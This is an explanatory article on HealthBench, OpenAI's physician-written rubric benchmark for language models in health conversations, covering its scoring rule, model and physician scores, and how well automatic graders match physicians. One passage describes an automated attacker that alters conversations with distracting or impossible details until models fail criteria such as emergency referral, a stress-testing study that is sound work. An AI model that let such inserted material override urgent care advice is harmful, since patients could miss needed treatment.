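# HealthBench: OpenAI's physician-rubric test of language models in health conversations

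## How HealthBench was built and how it scores a reply

HealthBench tests how well language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, respond in conversations about health. OpenAI released it in May 2025 and made the data and code public. The model under test reads a conversation and writes the next reply. A second language model, the grader, checks that reply against a list of statements that physicians wrote for that conversation, each worth a set number of points. The score is roughly the share of available points that the model's replies earn, averaged over 5,000 conversations.

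Before HealthBench, researchers usually tested language models on medicine with multiple-choice exam questions. MedQA, one of the best-known collections, draws on the United States Medical Licensing Examination and gives four options for each question, one of them correct. By 2025, strong models scored too closely on such questions to be distinguished. Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, reviewed 39 medical benchmarks and found that the leading models scored 84–90% on questions of this kind, with OpenAI's o1-preview at 96% on MedQA. When scores are that high, a few bad questions can account for a gap of a point or two. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, list entries in another popular set, PubMedQA, that are not questions at all. In a launch statement quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further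 into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI complained that many existing tests left the best models no room to improve.

An exam question also makes the model's task easier, because it gives all the relevant facts and lists the right answer among the options. People who write to a chatbot leave out facts and don't offer a list of possible answers. Gong and colleagues cite one comparison in which diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% on written case summaries to 62.7% in dialogues with patients. An open-ended test can give credit for asking about a missing fact, admitting doubt, or telling someone to call an ambulance. But it has no answer key, so someone has to write down what a good reply contains, and a person or a program has to judge whether each reply contains it.

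### From a list of situations to 5,000 conversations

Physicians first listed types of situation that a model might encounter. OpenAI used a purpose-built pipeline of language models to turn that list into conversations, which make up most of the set. According to Warner and colleagues, some of the rest came from red teaming, in which physicians tried to draw bad answers out of models, and others started from HealthSearchQA, a Google collection of health questions that people often type into a search engine. OpenAI then filtered the conversations for relevance, realism and internal consistency, and says it also selected them for difficulty. Physicians wrote the criteria for each conversation after this selection.

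So the situations and the marking scheme come from doctors, while in most cases the patient's words come from a language model.

OpenAI worked with 262 physicians, who had practiced in 60 countries and covered 26 specialties. Together they produced 48,562 different criteria. HealthDay's *OpenAI releases HealthBench dataset to test AI in health care* (2025) gives a total of more than 57,000, or a little over eleven per conversation. This total is larger because some criteria appear in many conversations and are counted each time.

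Each conversation is a fixed text that ends with a user's message. Some contain only that message, while others include several earlier turns between a user and a model, with the model's turns already written. The model under test writes one reply to the last message. It can earn points for asking a good question, but it never gets an answer, so the test cannot show how it would have used one.

### Themes, axes and subsets

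OpenAI sorted the conversations into seven themes. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a UK government re-implementation of the test, gives the number of conversations in each.

| Theme | What a good reply has to do | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Global health | Fit the advice to local resources, customs and diseases | 1,097 |
| Responding under uncertainty | Express doubt where the facts or the evidence are unclear | 1,071 |
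| Expertise-tailored communication | Match the language to a layperson or a clinician | 919 |
| Context seeking | Notice that key information is missing and ask for it | 594 |
| Emergency referrals | Recognize an emergency and direct the person to the right care | 482 |
| Health data tasks | Write a clinical note, summarize a record and the like | 477 |
| Response depth | Give as much detail as the user needs and no more | 360 |

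Each conversation has a theme, and each criterion has an axis, which is the aspect of the reply it judges. Completeness accounts for 39% of criteria, accuracy for 33%, context awareness (noticing cues about who is asking and from where, and asking for missing information) for 16%, communication quality for 8%, and instruction following for 4%. There is no separate axis for safety. Warner and colleagues' summary puts safety-relevant information under completeness, so a reply loses completeness points for omitting either a dangerous drug interaction or a useful diet tip, although a physician can give the drug interaction more weight.

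OpenAI also published two subsets. HealthBench Consensus contains 3,671 conversations and uses only 34 criteria, which OpenAI defined in advance for critical behaviors such as sending someone to hospital in an emergency. Several physicians had to agree that a criterion applied, and OpenAI's charts label the subset "Validated by 2+ Physicians". Because its criteria are fewer and more general, it captures less detail but leaves less room for dispute about what counts as right. HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 conversations on which the leading models of early 2025 did badly, and the best of them scored about 32%. These conversations may not be hard for a doctor.

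### What is in the conversations

In *Dissecting HealthBench*, Liu and Liu (2025) translated the non-English parts of the set, ran medical text-extraction software over all of it, and checked 100 conversations by hand. They found 674 different diseases, and 45.4% of the conversations mention at least one. Hypersensitivity, the medical term for allergic and similar reactions, is the most common, with 162 mentions. Dehydration has 104, diabetes has 94, and postpartum depression and pregnancy (which the software counted as a disease) have 74 each. Rare diseases make up 57 of the 674 diseases but only 176 of the 3,837 mentions.

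This mix plainly differs from what a clinic sees. Most of the conversations are synthetic, which Liu and Liu list first among the set's limitations, and they are based on situations that physicians chose. That makes it hard to accept Liu and Liu's reading of the mix as the "patient's voice", the concerns uppermost in the public's mind. Postpartum depression ranks above high blood pressure, stroke and anxiety, and this seems likelier to be because somebody put it on the list of situations than because the public asks about it more.

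A second analysis, *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* by Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues at Apple (2026), reached a similar conclusion. The team had a language model label each conversation by topic, purpose and risk. Two physicians reviewed a sample of 80 queries and judged 97% of the labels reasonable. The team excluded about a quarter of HealthBench as coming from health professionals and profiled the remaining 3,692 conversations. Of the 261 on mental health, 79 were about the period after childbirth, 49 about anxiety, 47 about other depression and only 12 about a suicidal crisis.

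By their other counts, more than a third of these users want to make sense of a symptom, and a fifth ask about medication. Of the conversations, 58.5% are labeled low risk and 9.3% high risk. Laboratory results appear in only 2.2% and people over 65 in 1.9%, so a model can do well on HealthBench while rarely having to read a blood test or advise an older person.

Liu and Liu count 85% of the 5,000 conversations as English, 3.8% as Spanish and 3.5% as Portuguese, with the rest in 29 other languages. The figure of 49 languages in press coverage refers to the languages the physicians speak.

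Rajkomar and colleagues found that 2,193 of their 3,692 consumer conversations, or 59.4%, consist of a single user message. This means that at least 44% of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations are one message long. Liu and Liu's word counts fit this finding, since a quarter of the conversations have 18 words or fewer. OpenAI's launch statement called the conversations multi-turn, and many later descriptions, including Liu and Liu's, incorrectly apply the word to all 5,000.

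### The scoring rule

Physicians gave each criterion a value between −10 and +10. Positive criteria describe things a reply should do, and negative ones describe faults. The grader, GPT-4.1 in OpenAI's original setup, receives the conversation, the reply and one criterion at a time, and returns "met" or "not met" with a short explanation. For a negative criterion, "met" means the reply has the fault. One pass over the full set requires more than 57,000 of these verdicts, and how closely they match physicians' own is disputed.

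The score for one reply is then:

**points of all criteria met, negative ones included ÷ sum of all the positive points**

In an invented example, a parent writes that a two-year-old has just swallowed a button battery. In this example, the physicians wrote five criteria, and a model's reply is scored as follows.

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to take the child to an emergency department now | +10 | Yes | +10 |
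| Explains that a stuck battery can burn the gullet within hours | +7 | No | 0 |
| Gives the number of a poison helpline | +5 | Yes | +5 |
| Asks when the child swallowed it | +3 | No | 0 |
| Advises making the child vomit | −8 | Yes | −8 |

The reply earns 10 + 5 − 8 = 7 points. The positive criteria add up to 25, so the score is 7/25, or 28%. The denominator does not include the −8. A reply gains no points for avoiding a fault. A score of 100% means the reply met every positive criterion and no negative one.

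Without the advice about vomiting, the same reply would score 15/25, or 60%. A reply that met the other three positive criteria but never mentioned a hospital would get the same score. The rule adds up points and has no requirement that a reply must meet before anything else counts. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) object to average scores of this sort in *ClinConsensus* because they reward scattered partial correctness. Their Chinese test has 30 equally weighted criteria per case, and a reply earns no credit unless it meets at least ten.

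HealthBench's physicians wrote some requirements twice, once as a reward and once as a penalty. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the Hard subset, in which a clinician describes a hemophilia patient whose joint bleed will not stop and whose blood pressure is falling. A reply earns 10 points for telling the clinician, in its first sentence or two, to call for help, and loses 10 for failing to direct them to emergency help. It also earns 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. Ravichandran and colleagues tested their own company's assistant, which mentioned fluids but gave no dose and never said to call for help. It scored −3/25 on these four criteria, or −12%. An opening line about calling the emergency team would have raised the score to 17/25, or 68%.

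Scores below zero do occur, then, and they stay in the average. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), a paper that uses HealthBench to compare ways of training medical models, writes the rule out in full: 

average the conversation scores, negative ones included, and only then cut the result off at 0% and 100%. Inspect Evals describes the same order of steps, and *InclusionMed* (2026) reports it for HealthBench Professional, the successor test that OpenAI brought out in 2026.

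Raising negative reply scores to zero before averaging can increase the overall score. Three replies that score 60%, 28% and −12% average 25.3%, but if a tester first raises the −12% to zero, the average becomes 29.3%. The pseudocode that Ravichandran and colleagues print uses this method, so it always produces a score equal to or higher than the one under OpenAI's rule.

Each conversation also counts equally, regardless of how many points it has. An 8-point penalty lowers a reply's score by 80 percentage points if the positive criteria total 10 points, and by about 13 if they total 60. The overall score is an average share of points, so a model that scores 60% has not necessarily given a good answer in 60% of conversations. Gong and colleagues list HealthBench's 60% as a "success rate" next to exam accuracies, which makes that misreading more likely.

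The final cut-off hides how far below zero a model's average falls. Many replies from weak models score zero or below, as *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* found for versions of Llama 3.1, a small open model from Meta. OpenAI's chart for the Hard subset puts its older model GPT-4o at 0.0%. An average over 1,000 conversations with partial credit is unlikely to come out at 0.0% by chance, so the true figure was most likely negative.

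## OpenAI's case: the scores it reported and the comparison with physicians

When OpenAI released HealthBench, it defended the test by saying that the conversations are realistic, that physicians decided what a good reply contains, and that the best models still had "substantial room for improvement" (quoted in HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 2025).

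OpenAI makes a good case for HealthBench. More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). In a launch statement quoted by Fierce Healthcare, OpenAI said it had made the conversations similar to real use, with questions from both laypeople and health workers. Developers can also check each reply against the physicians' criteria to see what their model missed, which an exam score doesn't show. The claim that the conversations are "realistic" is weaker, since most of them are synthetic.

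### The 2025 scores

OpenAI published these scores, in percent, for four of its own models in 2025.

| Model | Full set | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 |
| o1 | 41.8 | 7.9 | 91.5 |
| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5 thinking | 67.2 | 46.2 | 95.7 |

The last three are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On the full set, the score more than doubled from GPT-4o to GPT-5 thinking. Other companies' models scored in between. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* gives 54% for xAI's Grok 3 and 52% for Google's Gemini 2.5. Cheaper models also improved. GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and was 25 times as cost-effective. gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models that OpenAI let anyone download, reached 57.6%, about two points below o3. In 2025,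 then, HealthBench distinguished between models in a way that medical exams no longer could.

The three columns seem to show very different amounts of progress. Consensus scores start high because the criteria are few and general, and GPT-4o already met most of them. From GPT-4o to GPT-5 thinking, the Consensus score rises by 7 points, compared with 35 on the full set. But the share of Consensus points missed falls from 11.3% to 4.3%. Because this set covers critical behaviors, that fall probably matters more to patients than the nearly flat scores suggest. The order of the models near the top means little. A smaller version of GPT-5 thinking scored 96.5%, above the full-sized model.

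Scores on the Hard set start low by design, so a model's 32% there doesn't estimate how well it does with ordinary users. The Hard set also accounts for a large part of the later progress. Its 1,000 conversations are a fifth of the full set, which implies average scores on the other 4,000 of about 67% for o3 and 72% for GPT-5 thinking. From o3 to GPT-5 thinking, the gain was under 6 points on those conversations and almost 15 on Hard. Some of the gain on Hard may come from how OpenAI chose the set. A conversation can be included because the models of early 2025 happened to give poor replies to it, and a later model would then score higher without being any better.

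### The scores of late 2026

OpenAI publishes a system card, a document about tests and risks, with each major model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the scores below, which OpenAI adjusted for reply length. OpenAI corrected Astra's figures in late September after finding that it had misconfigured the test.

| Set | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
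| Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

Astra's 58.3% on the full set is nine points below the figure for GPT-5 thinking a year earlier, but the two scores aren't comparable, so the gap doesn't show a decline. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) explains that the company had moved to an updated implementation of HealthBench and recomputed the scores of older models. The adjustment for length raises Astra's score from 56.9%, because its replies are fairly short, so it doesn't explain the gap either.

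The September card covers five OpenAI models. Their best and worst scores differ by only 2.5 points on the full set and half a point on Consensus, but by almost 13 points on HealthBench Professional. OpenAI now thinks the original HealthBench is "approaching a noise ceiling" for leading models, meaning a level above which errors and disagreements in the marking hide any real difference between replies. It recommends HealthBench Professional instead, and says that gains on the newer test have predicted gains on its unpublished internal tests much better than gains on the original have.

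An outside group reached a similar result with a wider range of models. *InclusionMed* ran HealthBench on eight models from seven families, ranging from GPT-6 Astra to Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3.8 27B. The project drops any test on which the standard deviation of the eight scores is 4 points or less, and it dropped HealthBench for this reason. So OpenAI's claim about room for improvement held for little more than a year. A score of 58% leaves 42 points, but if OpenAI is right about the ceiling, better replies can't earn many of them.

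### The worst of sixteen replies, and altered questions

A language model gives a different reply each time someone asks it the same question, so a model with a good average score can still give some bad replies, and with hundreds of millions of users, some people will receive them. OpenAI measured how bad the worst replies are with a score called worst-at-k. The tester collects several replies to each conversation, takes the lowest score among k of them, and averages these lowest scores over all conversations. For example, if a model answers one question four times and scores 70%, 65%, 60% and 25%, its average is 55% and its worst-at-4 is 25%. When k = 1, worst-at-k is the same as the ordinary score.

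OpenAI reports that o3's score falls by about a third at k = 16, from an average of 60% to roughly 40%. If sixteen people sent o3 the same message, the worst reply would typically earn about 40% of the points. This is a large drop for what was then OpenAI's best model, and to the company's credit it published the figure. The lowest of sixteen scores reflects the grader's mistakes as well as the model's, since one wrongly harsh verdict can turn a decent reply into the worst of the batch. The drop also doesn't show what the bad replies were missing.

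Worst-at-k compares repeated replies to the same question, while *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the question changes. On 192 unaltered HealthBench cases, the best model, o3, scored 42%. This was well below its result on the full set, so the cases were harder than average or the team scored them differently. For each criterion that one of the six best models had met, such as referring the patient to an emergency department, an automated attacker then altered the conversation to make that model fail it. The attacker added distracting detail, misleading suggestions or physiologically impossible information. All six models then failed more than 70% of the time, with an average of 76%.

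That number is startling, but it measures success under attack. Unlike an ordinary patient, the attacker knew which criterion it was targeting and could try another approach if one failed. Some alterations may also change what a good reply would be. Once a conversation contains an impossible reading, questioning it may matter more than giving the original advice. Pan and colleagues suggest that high scores on fixed tests may reflect superficial memorization. Their result is consistent with that, but equally consistent with a model that has never seen HealthBench and is easily misled. Even the second would be a problem, because patients do arrive with wrong theories and irrelevant stories, and HealthBench's fixed conversations can't show how much these would change a model's reply.

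### Doctors against models

The claim that drew headlines was that OpenAI's models had outscored doctors. OpenAI had physicians produce replies to HealthBench conversations under three conditions and graded the results against the usual criteria:

- **Writing alone.** These physicians had no model replies to work from. They scored lowest.
- **Editing replies from September 2024 models.** The physicians improved on the replies, so they were still finding errors or gaps.
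- **Editing replies from April 2025 models, o3 and GPT-4.1.** The improvement disappeared. As The Decoder describes OpenAI's chart, the models' own replies matched or beat the physicians' on all five axes.

The scores don't establish that the models are better than doctors. OpenAI itself warned against the comparison, because doctors don't normally write chatbot-style replies. The scoring rule also favors fuller replies. In the button-battery example from the previous section, a doctor who wrote only "Take her to the emergency department now" would give the most important instruction but score 10/25, or 40%. A chatbot that gave the same instruction, explained the danger, added a helpline number and asked when it happened would score 100%, even though the doctor may know all of that and see no reason to type it.

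The editing results support the same conclusion. Physicians who could improve a 2024 model's reply evidently knew things the model had left out or got wrong, yet physicians writing from scratch scored below the models. Having a draft that already covers most of the relevant points explains this difference better than a shortage of medical knowledge. The April 2025 result is harder to dismiss, because the physicians had the full draft and still couldn't raise the score. There may have been little left to fix, or the physicians may have lost points by cutting text they thought useless, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

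The comparison still supports the narrower claim that a model's reply to a health question contains more of what physicians think it should than a quick written answer from a doctor working without AI. This is relevant to people whose alternative is a short message from a busy clinic, or no message at all. The comparison doesn't cover examining a patient, asking a follow-up question and using the answer, or being responsible for the outcome.

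In June 2026 OpenAI described a newer comparison that avoids some of these problems. Physicians wrote replies to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians then compared their replies with those of several models, reviewing 3,500 responses in all. The panel rated replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, the model that free ChatGPT users get, above the physicians' replies on every criterion. It also found that the model missed warning signs, failed to ask for needed context, and ignored local conditions less often than the physicians did.

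This is better evidence than the 2025 result because doctors judged the replies directly, without an automatic grader. A panel can still prefer a long, polished reply, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the panel knew which replies came from a model. Search Engine Journal noted that OpenAI's health claims for GPT-5.5 Instant come from its own evaluations.

### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026 OpenAI released a second test, HealthBench Professional, alongside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free version of its chatbot for verified health professionals in the United States. The test uses the same kind of physician-written criteria as HealthBench, but the person asking is a clinician. Its tasks cover patient care, writing and documentation, and medical research.

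OpenAI started from 15,079 conversations that clinicians had with models and kept 525 (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026, in *MDIA*). It chose difficult ones. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, about a third come from red teaming, in which doctors looked for the models' weak points, and the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would. The physicians who wrote replies for comparison again had unlimited time and web access.

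| Who wrote the reply | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 36.1 |

If anything, the selection of tasks should favor the physicians, because tasks that doctors designed to make models fail are not necessarily unusually hard for a doctor. The models still did as well as the physicians or better in most cases, which makes this result stronger than the 2025 one.

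The size of the lead over the physicians depends on the system. Cruz and Rey-Blanco tested their own company's system on the same 525 tasks and, by repeatedly resampling the tasks, estimated a standard error of about 2.3 points. OpenAI gave no such estimate for ChatGPT for Clinicians. If OpenAI's scores are about as uncertain, the difference between two of them has a standard error of roughly 3 points. The 15-point lead of ChatGPT for Clinicians over the physicians would then be far too large to be chance, but GPT-5.4's 4-point lead could be chance, as could Gemini's difference of 0.1 points.

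GPT-5.4 scored 11 points higher inside ChatGPT for Clinicians than it did alone. The product can search peer-reviewed sources, so it is the closer match for doctors who could use the web. The Decoder points out that outsiders can't tell how much of the gap comes from the clinical setup and how much from the way OpenAI built the test. Newer models not labeled for clinicians have since passed the product's launch score, including GPT-6 Astra, which reached 64.7 in September.

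In OpenAI's June comparison, a panel of physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant above physicians. On HealthBench Professional, however, it scored 38.4, or 40.7 before the adjustment for length, both below the 43.7 that OpenAI reported for physicians in April. OpenAI may have changed details of the scoring between April and May, but the simplest explanation is that the tasks differ. The June panel looked at representative health conversations, while HealthBench Professional consists of clinicians' questions that OpenAI selected for difficulty.

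Before launch, doctors tried ChatGPT for Clinicians in 6,924 conversations from their daily work and rated 99.6% of its replies safe and accurate. A product with that rating can still get a middling score, because a safe and accurate reply can miss many of the points on a physician's list, especially if OpenAI picked the question because it was hard.

### OpenAI as examiner and candidate

OpenAI built the test, supplies the grader and sells the products that score highest. Cruz and Rey-Blanco warn of a conflict of interest when a test's maker also sells models. They have the same conflict on a smaller scale, since their paper reports that their own company's system scored 3.7 points higher than ChatGPT for Clinicians.

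OpenAI's best answer to its critics is that it published the data and criteria for both tests. Anyone can object to a criterion, or run a rival model and report a different score. People have done so, and several criticisms of HealthBench rely on the published material. OpenAI also points to two outside evaluations, Stanford's MedHELM and the Medmarks suite, in which its models rank at the top. All this is a real defense against accusations that OpenAI made up the numbers or hid a test that no one else could pass.

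OpenAI says that a network of more than 260 physicians helps it decide what a good health reply looks like, and that their feedback both informs how ChatGPT responds and becomes criteria for its tests. A model shaped by one group's idea of a good answer will tend to do well on a test written by the same group, even if no one cheats. Publishing the criteria lets critics see that idea but doesn't remove the advantage. It also lets any developer, including OpenAI, train a model on the test.

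Outsiders can't easily check the most favorable score either. They can run GPT-5.4 themselves, but ChatGPT for Clinicians is open only to verified professionals in one country. The test setup also affects the score. About 22% of the 525 tasks include a follow-up message from the clinician, and Cruz and Rey-Blanco found that their system scored 5 to 6 points higher when given the whole conversation instead of only the last message. They say OpenAI has not documented which method it used for its product.

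The rerun in *InclusionMed* is the closest thing to an independent check on the models themselves, though it still used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the grader. It used eight replies per task. Among the project's ten highest-ranked models, GPT-6 Astra had the best HealthBench Professional score in all six named specialties, from surgery to psychiatry, so OpenAI's lead on its own test is reproducible. The order was different on PhysicianBench, where models carry out tasks in electronic patient records. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 62 of 100 cases, Claude Opus 5.5 61, Gemini 4 Argon 59 and GPT-6 Astra 46. Working in a record system is a different skill from writing a reply, so this gap doesn't prove that OpenAI's test favors OpenAI's models. But a hospital that used HealthBench Professional to choose a model for work in patient records would pick the wrong one.

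## Whether the automatic grader agrees with physicians

Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, but a language model, GPT-4.1, grades each reply against them. Part of the grading is mechanical. The grader's instructions require a reply to meet every part of a criterion, except for items that follow a phrase like "such as". Other verdicts need clinical judgment, for example whether a reply told someone clearly enough to go to hospital. If GPT-4.1 often got these wrong, the scores would be unreliable even if the criteria were good.

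### How OpenAI checked the grader

OpenAI had physicians grade the same replies as the automatic grader and compared the results, a check it calls the meta-evaluation. Each case consisted of a conversation, a model's reply and one criterion, which a physician marked "met" or "not met". Of the 262 physicians, 186 took part, giving 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 cases, or about two per case. OpenAI published the verdicts, and *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes them in detail.

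Counting how often a grader's verdicts match physicians' verdicts is a poor test of the grader. Physicians marked 77% of verdicts "met", so a program that always answered "met" would match them 77% of the time. Two physicians who looked at the same case agreed at nearly the same rate, about 77.5%.

OpenAI used macro F1 instead, which scores the two kinds of verdict separately and averages the results. For "met" verdicts the formula is:

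**F1 = 2 × cases that both marked "met" ÷ (cases the grader marked "met" + cases the physician marked "met")**

The F1 for "not met" works the same way. If 77 of a physician's 100 verdicts are "met", the program that always returns "met" has an F1 of 2 × 77 ÷ (100 + 77), or 0.87, for "met". Its F1 for "not met" is 0 because it never returns that verdict, so its macro F1 is about 0.44. The table compares the program with a second physician, whose figures follow from the published rates if every case has two physicians.

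| | Always says "met" | A second physician |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | 77% | 77.5% |
| F1 on "met" | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| F1 on "not met" | 0 | 0.51 |
| Macro F1 | 0.44 | 0.68 |

The difference comes entirely from the "not met" verdicts. Zheng and colleagues note that macro F1 gives both classes equal weight, so a grader's score falls when it passes bad replies as well as when it fails good ones.

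### GPT-4.1's result

The grader, GPT-4.1, reached a macro F1 of 0.709 when compared with physicians. Physicians compared with one another scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme. OpenAI concluded that the grader agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other.

This conclusion seems right for GPT-4.1. Comparing one overall figure with a range by theme isn't quite fair, but the rough overall figure for physicians, 0.68, is also close to GPT-4.1's 0.709. *PRBench* (2025), a different test with expert-written criteria, gives further support. Two experts had a macro F1 of 0.813 with each other, and GPT-4.1 averaged 0.802 with them. So GPT-4.1 matches experts better on a task where the experts agree more with each other.

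The result doesn't hold for every language model. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested five other graders on OpenAI's meta-evaluation. Alibaba's Qwen3 235B scored highest, at 0.68. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick each scored 0.64, and Gemma 3 27B scored 0.61. Newer and more capable models did not match physicians better.

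### Why physicians disagree

Physicians disagreed about whether a reply met a criterion in 22.5% of cases. The rate was highest for context seeking, at 30.0%, and lowest for responding under uncertainty, at 19.2%. Even for emergency referrals, it was 25.8%. Such disagreement isn't unusual in medicine. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies agreed 75.3% of the time.

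Borgohain and Mariathas then measured what accounts for the variation in physicians' verdicts. The criterion being applied explained 15.8% of it, since replies meet some criteria more often than others. The identity of the physician explained only 2.4%, and neither explained the remaining 81.8%. A few harsh or lenient physicians therefore cause little of the disagreement, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual ones lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points.

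That 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians and ordinary differences between replies, such as when two physicians both pass a good reply and both fail a bad one. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance within a case is half the rate at which pairs of physicians disagree. On that basis, about 59 of the 82 points come from physicians disagreeing about the same case, and about 23 from differences between cases on which they agree. Disagreement still accounts for much more of the variance than either the criterion or the physician does.

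Very little predicted which cases would split physicians. The criterion explained 3.6–6.9% of the variation in disagreement, depending on the method. A statistical model that used features such as the length of the reply and the wording of the criterion did only slightly better than chance. The most useful clue was a set of labels that physicians had given to some of the conversations in a separate exercise. Across 8,526 cases, the disagreement rates were:

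| Kind of conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Information is missing or the wording is ambiguous | 3,420 | 28.0% |
| Only the medicine itself is uncertain | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Neither | 2,730 | 13.2% |

Surprisingly, medical uncertainty made no difference. Perhaps physicians who don't know the answer can still agree that a reply should express doubt. When a conversation leaves out the patient's age or medication, each physician may imagine a different patient and judge the reply accordingly.

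The lesson for people who write test cases is to include the facts a physician would need to judge the reply. Borgohain and Mariathas expect only a modest gain, because these labels explain 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. The practical gain could be larger, since disagreement across these cases would fall from about 19% to 13% if better writing brought the first group down to the third group's level.

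But filling every gap would spoil the context-seeking conversations, which leave out facts on purpose. For these, it would make more sense for the criterion to state exactly what the reply must ask, so that physicians don't have to decide which missing fact matters.

The data can't show which physician was right when two disagreed. In 94.1% of cases there were only two graders, so a disagreement left no majority. No physician graded the same case twice, so some disagreements may reflect inconsistency rather than a real difference of opinion. A newer Chinese test, *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), had three senior physicians mark each criterion independently and used the majority verdict. That design would be better for HealthBench too, though it would cost more.

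### Matching physicians is not the same as being right

Borgohain and Mariathas argue that the 0.709 reflects disagreement among physicians rather than a limitation of the model. Disagreement does limit the score, because when two physicians split, any verdict contradicts one of them. But a grader that was right whenever two physicians agreed, and guessed on the rest, would still have a macro F1 of about 0.84.

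So GPT-4.1 must also sometimes contradict physicians who agree with each other. If it marks criteria as met about as often as physicians do, it contradicts them in roughly one in eight of the cases where two physicians agree. By the same calculation, a third physician would contradict them in about one in seven. The grader is as good as another physician, but a single physician's judgment is not a very reliable guide to what a panel would decide.

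Random grading errors mostly cancel out over more than 57,000 verdicts, so they do little harm to a model's average score, although they can badly distort the score of a single reply. Consistent errors shift the average. A grader that is slightly too strict lowers every model's score, and one that is more lenient toward a certain style raises the scores of models that write that way. Macro F1 doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of error.

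### The criteria that OpenAI didn't check

OpenAI's meta-evaluation covers only the 34 shared criteria of HealthBench Consensus. Physicians wrote nearly all of HealthBench's criteria for one specific conversation each. The main score depends mostly on these conversation-specific criteria, but the meta-evaluation doesn't directly measure how well GPT-4.1 applies them.

Criteria written for a single conversation might be easier to apply than the shared ones, because "Gives the number of a poison helpline" leaves less room for opinion than a general criterion about whether a reply showed enough caution. They might also be harder, because they may be badly worded or need specialist knowledge, whereas several physicians had to agree on the shared criteria.

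Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) provide some of the missing evidence in *JHealthBench-L*. They adapted 79 HealthBench conversations and their criteria for use in Japan. Two physicians marked a model's reply to each conversation, and a group that included physicians settled their disagreements. The two physicians agreed on 75.6% of verdicts, with a macro F1 of 0.756. Nine versions of newer graders had macro F1 scores between 0.795 and 0.851 against the settled verdicts.

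This is encouraging because it suggests that language models can apply criteria written for single conversations. It isn't evidence that they do so better than physicians, even though all nine graders scored above 0.756. Against the settled verdicts, which are a cleaner standard than one doctor's opinion, the two physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898, higher than any grader. However, the physicians had an advantage because the settled verdicts started from their own. Reviewers had also corrected faulty criteria before the final comparison, and GPT-4.1 was not among the graders.

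Hisada and colleagues also compared English-language graders with OpenAI's original physician verdicts on 52 conversations that appear in both datasets. The graders' agreement with the physicians was 0.667–0.674, lower than the physicians' agreement with one another (0.728), though the sample was small, at 412 cases.

### What happens when the grader changes

Many later users of HealthBench have used a grader other than GPT-4.1. Warner and colleagues replaced it with GPT-5 mini in their Medmarks suite because they found GPT-4.1 slow and expensive. People who compared graders' work blind on a sample of the suite's tests had helped them choose GPT-5 mini as their main grader. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) used GPT-4.1 mini after OpenAI's content filter rejected every attempt to grade HealthBench with GPT-5.5. It wrongly describes GPT-4.1 mini as OpenAI's reference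 grader, which was the full-sized GPT-4.1.

Two graders can match physicians about equally well and still give very different scores. The table shows some of Hisada and colleagues' results on the Japanese conversations. The last column is the average difference between the grader's score and the score based on the settled physician verdicts.

| Grader | Macro F1 | Difference in score, in points |
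|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.851 | −4.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.850 | −8.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.847 | −13.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.824 | −19.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.795 | −21.9 |

All the graders were too strict, but by different amounts. Qwen3.8 27B and Gemini 3.8 Flash have almost the same macro F1, yet their scores for the same replies differ by more than 8 points. The gap between the most lenient and the strictest grader is 17 points. For comparison, GPT-5 thinking was only about 7 points ahead of o3 on the full HealthBench set in 2025.

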